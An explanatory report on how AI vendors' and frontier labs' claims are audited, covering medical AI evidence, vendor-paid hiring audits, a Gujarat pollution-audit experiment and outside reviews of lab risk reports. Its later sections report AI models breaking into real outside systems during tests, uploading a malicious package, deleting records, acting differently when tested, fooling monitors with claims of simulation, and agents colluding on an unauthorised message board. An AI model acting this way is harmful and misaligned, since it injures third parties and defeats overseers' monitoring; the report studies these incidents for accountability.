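| 1,357 FDA-authorised devices | A study of patient outcomes, such as deaths or readmissions | 99.8% |

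The figures in the last column differ mostly because the reviewers looked for different kinds of evidence. A product can have a sound accuracy study but no registered trial, and an accuracy study may be enough for software that only measures an organ.

The title of the paper by Abulibdeh and colleagues also claims more than their method supports. They found trials through registration numbers in the FDA's summaries, ran an automated search for outcome studies, and did not systematically look for unregistered research. They could easily have missed a trial that outsiders began after the FDA cleared the product. "Three that we found" would be accurate. But the true number would have to be many times larger to change the conclusion that patient-outcome studies are rare. The researchers also did not compare these products with devices that don't use AI, so the shortage may be typical of medical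 devices in general.

A product without a published study may still have passed a private test. European rules require clinical evidence before certification, but the vendor doesn't have to publish it. Outside readers can't check the claim without a published study, but the lack of one isn't a reason to doubt it.

### Sampling the claims themselves

A few researchers have started from vendors' marketing rather than from counts of papers, which do not show whether advertising is true. Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023), in *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared the marketing of 119 medical devices with the summaries of their FDA clearances. They classed the marketing as consistent with the summary for 81% of the devices, discrepant for 13% and debatable for 7%. Some makers of the discrepant devices advertised AI features that the FDA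 had not cleared.

The 81% is the closest figure to a confirmation rate from a sample that wasn't chosen for scandal. But it covers claims about what the software is and what the FDA agreed to, which a vendor is unlikely to get wrong by accident. Claims about how well a product works may be true much less often, or more often, and the comparison didn't test them.

The broadest recent sample comes from veterinary medicine, where North American vendors need no federal approval before selling AI tools. David Brundage's *A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure* (2026) covers 71 clinical products, found in November 2025 through conference exhibitor lists, business directories, app stores and Google. Brundage (not the Brundage of the frontier-auditing papers) saved a copy of each vendor's website and checked the public documents for 25 kinds of information, including accuracy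 figures, the animals in the training data and known failures.

For 45 of the 71 products (63%), he found none of the 25. He found peer-reviewed evidence or properly supported accuracy figures for 7 of the 19 imaging products but only 1 of the 47 that generate text, such as scribes and record summarisers. He scored strictly, giving no credit for a claim like "92% sensitivity" without a sample size, a margin of error or a citation. He was also the only person scoring, and some vendors may share more with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

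This survey measures missing support, and an unsupported claim can still be true. It does suggest that advertising abilities without showing evidence, the practice behind the FTC's cases, is common in at least one market that regulators have largely left alone. David Brundage also describes imaging vendors that cite a good study of one condition while selling a product that looks for dozens. An auditor would confirm the claim for that condition but have no evidence to check for the others.

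Some claims are too unclear to test. *How AI should be used in radiology* (2024) examines the official statements of purpose for 139 commercial products and finds 13 with disclaimers that appear to contradict the claim. For instance, some vendors said their product helped diagnose or triage patients but was "not for diagnostic use". If such a product missed a tumour, the vendor could cite the disclaimer to deny that it had promised to find one.

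### A ceiling without a floor

In March 2023, 34% of European radiology software products had no published paper, so the medical literature could have confirmed the main claims of at most 66%. Counting only papers independent of the vendor lowers this upper limit to roughly half. The surveys did not compare the papers with the advertisements, so they provide no lower limit. Both upper limits may have risen since, because older products tend to accumulate studies.

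No such limit exists for legal research tools, hiring software, coding assistants or chatbots. Regulators keep lists of medical devices, which give researchers a denominator for calculating rates. New York City doesn't keep a list even of the hiring tools that have been audited.

No one can count the individual claims that have never been tested, either. They include claims about the 59 or so radiology products without a paper, but a product with one published accuracy study may also advertise, without testing, that it saves time, works equally well for everyone and improves patients' health. Of the newer radiology papers, 57% were about accuracy and only 24% were about effects on decisions, patients or costs. Most claims of benefit for these products have probably never been tested in a published study.

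## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

Vendors could fill some of these gaps by hiring auditors, as several makers of hiring software have done. But a hired auditor depends on the vendor for the fee, and perhaps for the next contract. The best evidence that this dependence distorts results comes from pollution audits in India, where economists changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked, and false reports fell by about 80%. The evidence on AI audits is much more limited, but it suggests that a vendor's influence over the auditor's questions can matter as much as the fee.

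### How a vendor can shape an honest audit

The X-ray vendor could influence an audit in several ways without anyone lying. It could select an auditor known for being lenient, and any auditor it pays has a reason to keep it happy. It could also limit the audit to clinic patients, excluding mass screening, restrict access to its test data, or keep a bad report private.

Different parties can choose the auditor, pay for the audit and control publication. For example, a vendor can pay for an audit and still give up any say over publication, while a government could pay an auditor that the vendor had chosen.

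A vendor that controls which audits are published can distort the record even if every auditor is careful. Suppose the X-ray software is 90% accurate, and the vendor pays five honest auditors to test it on 200 images each. If the vendor publishes only the best result, the published figure will be above 92% on average.

The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reports that nondisclosure agreements almost always covered audits of algorithms. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded an auditing company, said she had turned down work when companies demanded to review her findings before publication. Cathy O'Neil, founder of the auditing firm ORCAA, said she most often lost work because companies' lawyers feared learning of a problem the company couldn't fix. Companies that hire an auditor may therefore be more confident of a good result than those that don't.

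### Reassigning auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year and reports pollution readings to the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules required auditors to have technical degrees and renew their certification every two years, and barred them from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. Auditors could also lose their certification for a false report.

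But the factories still chose and paid the auditors. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), although a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. With fees that low, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test an alternative. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system for two years and left the rest under the old one. In the new system, they assigned each factory a random auditor, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the repeat readings earned 52,500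 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups. The percentages below are based on their regression estimates.

| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
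| According to the repeat checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, the false readings tended to fall just below the limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported 73% of factories as being between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. In the repeat checks, only 19% were in that range and 59% were over the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a factory in the new system than at one in the old system. The same firms reported differently under different incentives, so the result can't be due to more honest firms joining the new system.

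About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than at those under the old one. The difference was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit was less than three percentage points higher, which could be due to chance. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system also affected the average, and when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

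### What the experiment cannot separate

The new system changed selection, payment and checking together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The accuracy bonus may have had an effect of its own, because reported pollution at factories in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers did not randomise who received the bonus.

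Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, even with occasional checks. If the fee were too low, an assigned auditor would still have a reason to skip the measurements.

A difference between pollution audits and AI audits also limits how far the result applies. Gujarat's rules fixed which pollutants the auditors measured, so the obvious way to please a client was to misreport a reading. An AI vendor can often get a favourable report from a truthful auditor by agreeing on favourable questions. Randomly assigning auditors would not prevent this unless someone other than the vendor also set the questions.

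### What pymetrics paid for

The hiring-assessment company pymetrics had applicants play twelve computer games and compared their play with that of the employer's best staff. It claimed that every model it released satisfied the four-fifths rule for sex and for race. In 2020 it paid a team at Northeastern University to check this claim. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the audit.

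The team took several precautions. The university received the money as a grant, which pymetrics paid in full before seeing the results. The auditors could publish whatever they found after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem, but had to keep its code, data and internal manuals confidential. They did not tell pymetrics which tests they planned to run. Christo Wilson, who led the audit, also agreed not to work for pymetrics' competitors, though this protects the company's secrets more than the auditor's independence. The team's web page, *Algorithm Audits*, links to that agreement, the contract and the budget.

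The audit covered five questions. For each, the team examined the code, data or procedures that pymetrics supplied.

| Question | Finding |
| --- | --- |
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? | Yes, for two sexes and five racial and ethnic groups |
| Do the models use sex or race as an input? | No |
| Can a client get a biased model past the test by supplying manipulated data? | The auditors tried and failed |
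| Could a careless or malicious employee release a biased model? | The software would allow it, but a second employee reviews every model |
| Does the way pymetrics fills in missing data hide bias? | Missing data differed between groups, but this did not change whether the model passed |

The auditors confirmed the claim about how pymetrics tested its standard models before release. They assumed that pymetrics had given them representative material, and partly checked this by watching an employee build and release a model.

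They also agreed in advance not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule and not to test combinations of race and sex. Leaving out these combinations could hide a large disparity. Suppose a tool selects 60% of White men and Black women but only 40% of White women and Black men, with equal numbers in each group. Men and women have equal selection rates, and so do Black and White applicants, yet two of the four combinations have an impact ratio of 0.67. The auditors explained that US regulators did not treat these combinations as protected groups. New York City's law later required auditors to report them.

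The audit also did not examine whether the games identify good workers. Wilson told HR Brew that he did not feel fully qualified to judge this because he is not a cognitive scientist (*What does an "audit" for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?*, 2022).

In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) object that pymetrics funded the audit and limited its scope, and that four of the audit paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. They doubt the paper would have appeared if the results had been bad. They add that Wilson sat on the executive committee of the conference that published it, and that pymetrics then advertised its product as "independently audited".

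Wilson and his co-authors had addressed some of these objections in advance. They wrote that pymetrics staff had not altered the audit's methods or results. The Northeastern team also wrote a report on its own, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, and published it with one section removed at pymetrics' request. The contract allowed the team to publish a bad result, though pymetrics probably would not have co-written a paper about it. The criticism of the audit's scope is harder to answer, because precautions about payment and publication don't broaden what the audit examined.

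### HireVue's "representative" case

HireVue, which sells software that scores video interviews and games, hired O'Neil's firm, ORCAA, to audit one use of the software. *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers assessments of early-career applicants, in which the software ranked candidates and the lowest-ranked were rejected. ORCAA read HireVue's documents and interviewed its staff, a client and groups representing job candidates. According to The Markup, ORCAA did not examine the code or the training data. HireVue said it had not restricted ORCAA's access.

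ORCAA concluded that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also wrote that its review was "not a comprehensive audit" and that the case it examined was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. In its press release, HireVue (2021) quoted the favourable conclusion and called the case "a representative use case".

Several news outlets accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit. HireVue replied that it had specified the scenario in its press release and made the report public. It also said it and ORCAA had picked a case that overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. That may be true, but the claim is HireVue's own, and the auditor had explicitly declined to vouch for it. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* adds that HireVue put the report behind a nondisclosure agreement.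 Both accounts of the report's availability could be right if anyone could download it after accepting the terms.

HireVue overstated what the audit covered, but nothing in the public record suggests that ORCAA changed a finding to please its client. ORCAA did take HireVue's word that it had made the promised improvements. It also praised HireVue for volunteering for the audit and called this evidence that the company cared about fairness, which an auditor has no good way to test.

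Brookings judges the pymetrics audit much more thorough than ORCAA's and points out that the academics who conducted it had other income, while ORCAA depended on audit contracts. This fits the theory that financial dependence weakens audits, but two cases can't establish it. The teams also used different methods, and ORCAA chose to focus on how the software affected people.

### New York's independent auditors

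New York City's hiring law bars auditors with certain ties to the tool, the employer or the vendor, but it lets the employer or vendor choose and pay the auditor. HireVue's audits under the law began in January 2023, according to HrTech Cube.

The market looks small. The audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected came from only 11 auditors and covered tools from 22 vendors. If the vendors hired the auditors and spread the work evenly, each auditor would have two vendors as clients and would lose half of this business if one left. The collection is incomplete, and these totals do not show how much of the work the largest auditors had. Still, they suggest that even an auditor that meets the city's definition of independence might find it expensive to offend a client.

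### The case for letting vendors pay

Vendors control the code and data that a thorough audit needs. The Northeastern team could try to get a biased model past pymetrics' checks only because the company gave it the software. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, an auditor and researcher, told The Markup that auditors without access to a company's code had risked breaking computer-access laws.

Wilson and colleagues considered working for free but worried this would set a precedent that only unpaid audits count as objective. Few academics or journalists could afford to do unpaid audits, and much of the work would fall on graduate students. A neutral source of money would have solved the problem, but Wilson and colleagues didn't have one.

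A vendor-paid audit can improve a product even when it gives the public little information. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of video answers for human review because they contained too little to score. An analysis prompted by ORCAA's audit found that the software set aside answers from some ethnic groups more often, mainly because they were very short. HireVue then began scoring short answers automatically, and ORCAA reported that the gap had closed.

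Without an audit of this kind, there is often no public audit. Amazon found that its résumé-screening tool was biased against women and eventually shut it down. The public learned of this only when a Reuters reporter uncovered it a few years later.

### Which powers to take away

Reformers have proposed several ways to make auditors more independent. Each one takes a different power from the vendor.

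| Remedy | What the vendor loses | What it may still control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public assignment | The choice of auditor | Scope and access |
| Pooled fees | The power to reward or punish the auditor | Scope and access |
| Accreditation | The option of hiring an unqualified auditor | The choice among accredited auditors, and their pay |
| Publication rights | The power to hide a bad result | The choice of auditor, pay and scope |
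| Legal protection for uninvited researchers | The threat of legal action against them | Access to internal code and data |

Public assignment and pooled fees have the best evidence, but the Gujarat experiment tested them only together with repeat checks and a fee high enough to cover the work. New York could try the same package, since it already requires the audits. The city could charge a flat fee, assign auditors at random and have another firm repeat one audit in five. If it started with a random half of the tools, it could also learn whether the Gujarat result holds for software.

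Random assignment is harder in a field with few specialists. In 2021 Chowdhury put the number of reputable auditing firms at 10 to 20. A city drawing at random might assign a computer scientist to a tool whose main weakness is the psychology behind it, so it would first have to narrow the pool to auditors with the right expertise. HireVue dealt with the need for different kinds of expertise by hiring ORCAA to examine bias and a second firm to examine whether its assessments were valid.

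Accreditation looks weak on its own, because Gujarat's auditors were certified and still misreported on a large scale. It would do more if paired with a standard for what an audit must contain. Brookings proposes that auditors examine a representative sample of a vendor's models, get direct access to some combination of its data, code and models, and not assume good faith. It suggests that the HireVue review might not count as an audit under a clear standard. Brookings also recommends government oversight and legal liability for auditors. Financial accounting has both, yet Ernst & Young missed an alleged $2 billion fraud at its client Wirecard.

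Giving auditors the right to publish their results is probably the easiest remedy, and pymetrics agreed to it voluntarily. But a vendor that expects a bad result can refuse to sign a contract with that term, or can commission private audits and fix the problems before inviting a public one. Fixing the problems first may be good for customers, but it makes the published results a poor guide to how products performed when they were first sold. A public register that listed each audit when the contract was signed would at least show how many were never published.

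Uninvited researchers avoid these problems because the vendor does not choose, pay or instruct them. Raji and colleagues argue that AI policy has neglected what other fields have learned about enabling third parties to participate. Researchers working without Amazon's involvement, for example, exposed racial and gender bias in its face-recognition software. Legal protection would make it safer for researchers to test products that anyone can access through a customer account. It would help less with hiring tools, because an outsider can't calculate their impact ratios for real applicants without the employers' records.

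## What have outside tests of frontier labs' claims found?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. With each new model, a lab usually publishes a system card, which reports its tests of the model and the safeguards it has added. These documents include claims about ability, such as how many hard mathematics problems the model can solve, and about safety, such as whether it would take harmful actions without being told to. Anyone with a customer account can test many of the ability claims. To check a safety claim, an outsider often needs unreleased models, internal records or interviews with staff, and the lab controls access to all of them.

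### OpenAI's 25% on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model and said the model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems of which no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI, which built FrontierMath, tested o3 when OpenAI released it to the public in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10%.

OpenAI used an early set of 180 problems and Epoch AI used a later set of 290, but this difference can't explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on the later set is about 29 correct answers. Even if the later set included all 180 early problems and all 29 correct answers were to those problems, the released model would have scored only 16% on OpenAI's set.

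The amount of computation probably explains more of the gap. OpenAI had let the model do far more computation on each problem than a customer would normally pay for, and its December results also included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch AI's. OpenAI had also changed the model, tuning the released version for speed and everyday use, according to an employee. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had run the December version on its own benchmark, also reported that the released o3 was a different model.

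OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath and held most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed this only when OpenAI announced o3. Epoch AI said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems and solutions. The funding was a good reason to want an independent test, but it doesn't explain the gap, because a model that had learned the answers should have done well on Epoch AI's test too.

The claim may well have been true of a version and computing budget that OpenAI never sold, but the released product scored 10%.

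### Was Claude Mythos Preview a leap in hacking?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was so good at hacking that only selected organisations would get it. They would use it to secure their own software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. A warning like this can also work as an advertisement, and sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and separates two skills that an attacker needs and that Anthropic had mentioned together. One is finding vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in a program's code. The other is exploiting a known vulnerability, for example to crash the program or run the attacker's own code.

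The evidence supports Anthropic's claims about exploiting vulnerabilities. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which test this skill, into an index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Epoch AI took the scores from papers, public leaderboards and the labs' own documents. Of the four benchmarks behind most of the jump, one was Anthropic's and another came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body.

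Epoch AI found that some testers had seen little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 because they had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, or had used benchmarks on which both models were already close to the maximum score. The version that Glasswing partners received was much stronger.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports that the model improved on capture-the-flag exercises, in which it has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It improved more on simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps. It completed one of these networks, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model AISI tried had failed all 10. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI could not determine whether the model could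 attack well-defended systems.

The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is harder to interpret. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations. The total was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May, just after Mythos Preview arrived. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to Project Glasswing, and a company that searches much more code will find more vulnerabilities even with an old tool.

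The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of software, had already run several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, which the maintainers thought was a small number. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Only one of its five reports was right, but that can happen even with a good tool when true cases are rare, as in the city's X-ray screening.

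Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was very good at finding vulnerabilities, but that earlier models were too. Mythos Preview's practical advantage may be that it wastes less of people's time, because it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which vulnerabilities are serious. The public evidence *confirmed* Anthropic's claim of a leap in exploiting vulnerabilities, but its claim of a leap in finding them remains *untestable* without a comparison in which an older model gets the same code and budget.

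### Four types of safety claim

A lab can claim that its model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards prevent misuse of an ability the model has, that the model behaves as intended, or that the lab has followed its own rules. METR, the nonprofit that measured how AI affects experienced programmers, has examined all four types of claim.

Many of METR's published reviews concern Anthropic, which writes long risk reports and has let METR read the private versions. METR also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, and says it has piloted risk assessments with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. A company that invites reviewers gives them more chances to find mistakes, so the amount of published criticism is not evidence that Anthropic's claims are less reliable than its rivals'.

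### Can the models automate research?

One of the labs' worries is that a model able to automate research and development (R&D) might speed up dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field.

METR (2026) reviewed that argument using non-public material and agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing of questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that Anthropic had not considered that AI could speed up AI research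 substantially well before it fully automated the work.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own test results and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a field. In the FTC's terms, the claim was probably true but unsubstantiated. Developers also can't use public experience with a model to decide whether to release it.

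METR also reviewed changes that Anthropic prepared to the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* still finds that the report does not adequately support its conclusion, and notes that the conclusion does not apply to Mythos Preview, a stronger model. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month before METR published its reviews on May 8.

Testing the newer models directly has become harder. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. METR concluded that its tasks could no longer establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research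 task it made poor choices about which results mattered.

A model's failure on hard tasks is some evidence that it lacks an ability, but if it passes nearly all of them, the reviewer needs harder tasks or other evidence to support that claim. When METR (2026) reviewed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. METR could judge whether Anthropic's information was consistent and fitted earlier trends, but it had far too little time to repeat most of the measurements.

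### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, again rated the risk from automated R&D as low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic was less confident this time, because the models had become too capable for its best tests. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

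METR read the private version, which expressed less certainty. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

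The public statement was accurate if the figure was 1.97. But 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in any estimate of this kind, and readers of the statement would not have known how close the estimate was to 2.

The difference matters because Anthropic has set an early warning threshold for this risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. It published this view on November 5, nearly four months after July 15.

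On the same day, METR released its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Between August 12 and October 29, Anthropic had shown METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, and had let METR interview researchers. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Most of its team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

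Part of this estimate came from an index that combines many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, scores on the index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Under other assumptions about how hard the tasks were, this ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October. If so, AI's contribution to a doubling would be a factor of about 1.8. With an overall factor anywhere from 1.3 to 3, AI's contribution would range from about 1.2 to 2.6. METR had unusually good access for an outsider, but it couldn't determine whether the company was above or below a factor of two.

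Readers have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check and wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

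News coverage also left out the qualifications. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's finding covered tasks with clear instructions and gradable results, and it is still unknown whether the gains carry over to open-ended work. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated that as very loose evidence. Faster individual work also does not translate directly into faster progress for the company, because a researcher who sets up ten experiments in an afternoon may still have to wait for the training runs.

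### A missed publication date?

Outsiders can sometimes check whether a lab follows its own rules by comparing its public documents. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a 2026 forum post, checks Anthropic's compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules the company sets for itself. The policy requires Anthropic to discuss publicly how a significantly more capable model changes the analysis in its latest risk report. Anthropic published its discussion of Mythos Preview on April 7, the day it announced the model.

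The post argues that this was late because outside companies already had the model. It cites Anthropic's statement that a small set of external customers had received access through a limited research programme. It also cites the launch announcement, in which partners described their experience with the model, so they must have had access before launch day. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since it depends on when access began and whether a limited programme counts as the kind of release that triggers the duty. Anthropic's access records could settle the first question, but the second depends on how the company interprets its own policy.

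### Safeguards and behaviour

METR (2026) reports that a researcher it placed inside Anthropic got past the company's monitoring of its AI agents with modest effort, although METR thinks this would be very hard for current models. The August risk report also disclosed that Anthropic had overlooked a gap in a classifier, a type of program labs use to screen for misuse, for eleven months. Anthropic then revised one of its earlier risk ratings for chemical and biological weapons, as ai.rud.is points out.

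Claims about behaviour concern what a model does when nobody is trying to misuse it. A model is misaligned if it acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving its users or sabotaging work. In October 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's first pilot report on sabotage and found the evidence reasonably complete and the redactions justified on balance.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's behaviour tests were. A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there might be more. It also said it was more confident because the public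 had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

Neither Anthropic nor METR knew at the time that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into real outside systems during a test in January 2026. Anthropic discovered this in August. The discovery supports METR's suspicion that Anthropic's tests had missed things, but it doesn't contradict METR's statement, which was about public use of the finished model.

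Anthropic's August report raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

### When test models reached the real internet

Anthropic discovered the January incident while following up three others, which it had disclosed on July 30. In its first account, Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. In three cases, a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Each model had been doing a capture-the-flag exercise built by Irregular, an outside testing company. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models were running without the hacking safeguards in Anthropic's products.

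In September, Anthropic published a much longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, and added the fourth incident.

| Model | What it did | What it wrote in its reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, then used credentials from a system that had installed it to enter a security company's database | That its surroundings were simulated |
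| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records | That the company was real but part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped | That the internet was a replica, until it concluded otherwise |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet analysed in depth |

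Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation. It had called the incidents closer to operational failures because the models repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs from what they wrote.

To check the written reasoning, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown individual pieces of evidence without the task's history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that, in the original run, the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that favoured continuing and had been reckless in pursuing its task.

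When Anthropic restarted the run in which the research model had decided to stop its attack, the model continued attacking most of the time. Opus 4.7 did better in the same test, and attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. But the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly writing that the environment was simulated, so the result can't show how often they would attack a system they had good reason to think was real.

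### What the self-report can establish

Anthropic's account is strong evidence that these incidents happened, because a company has little reason to invent a break-in by its own product. Its admission that testing before release "did not warn us" about misalignment this severe is credible for the same reason. Anthropic also published the full record of the Mythos 5 run, so outsiders can check its interpretation of the most serious case.

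The account is weaker evidence that nothing else happened. Anthropic's first search missed a set of runs that had internet access, including the January incident. The company then searched about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. A search that large is reassuring, but Anthropic chose the search terms and used its own model to judge its models' behaviour. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. The search could have missed a similar case through the same kind of mistake.

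Outsiders had already helped uncover two more incidents before publishing any review of the record. Anthropic found the missing runs while collecting material for METR, so the prospect of an outside investigation helped uncover the fourth incident. AISI found the other. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says AISI reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during AISI's tests. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so the configuration error in Irregular's exercises can't explain that case.

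METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents for at least eight weeks. The agreement gives it access to records from outside the incident periods and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with it. In early December, METR's homepage featured its investigation of OpenAI but no report on Anthropic's incidents.

The OpenAI investigation, into the Hugging Face breach, gives some idea of what outsiders can add. METR had planned to spend two days on site, but the data had gaps, and OpenAI invited it back twice. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and that 700 of them took part in the attack. METR's reconstruction suggests that they wanted to learn how a hacking benchmark calculated its scores.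 METR also found that 7% of the records it examined were spoofed. An investigator who relied on such records alone could reach the wrong conclusion, much as Anthropic had when it took its models' written reasoning at face value.

### How labs describe outside tests

The phrase "evaluated by METR" in a system card could describe very different kinds of work. Brundage and colleagues write that labs give outsiders non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that labs can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Public accounts seldom give the exact conditions of a test or reveal whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

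METR does disclose its terms, and they varied considerably within three months of 2026.

| METR's work | What it could examine | The lab's power over the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, August | Records at OpenAI's offices, without queries to the main model | Could redact non-public information |
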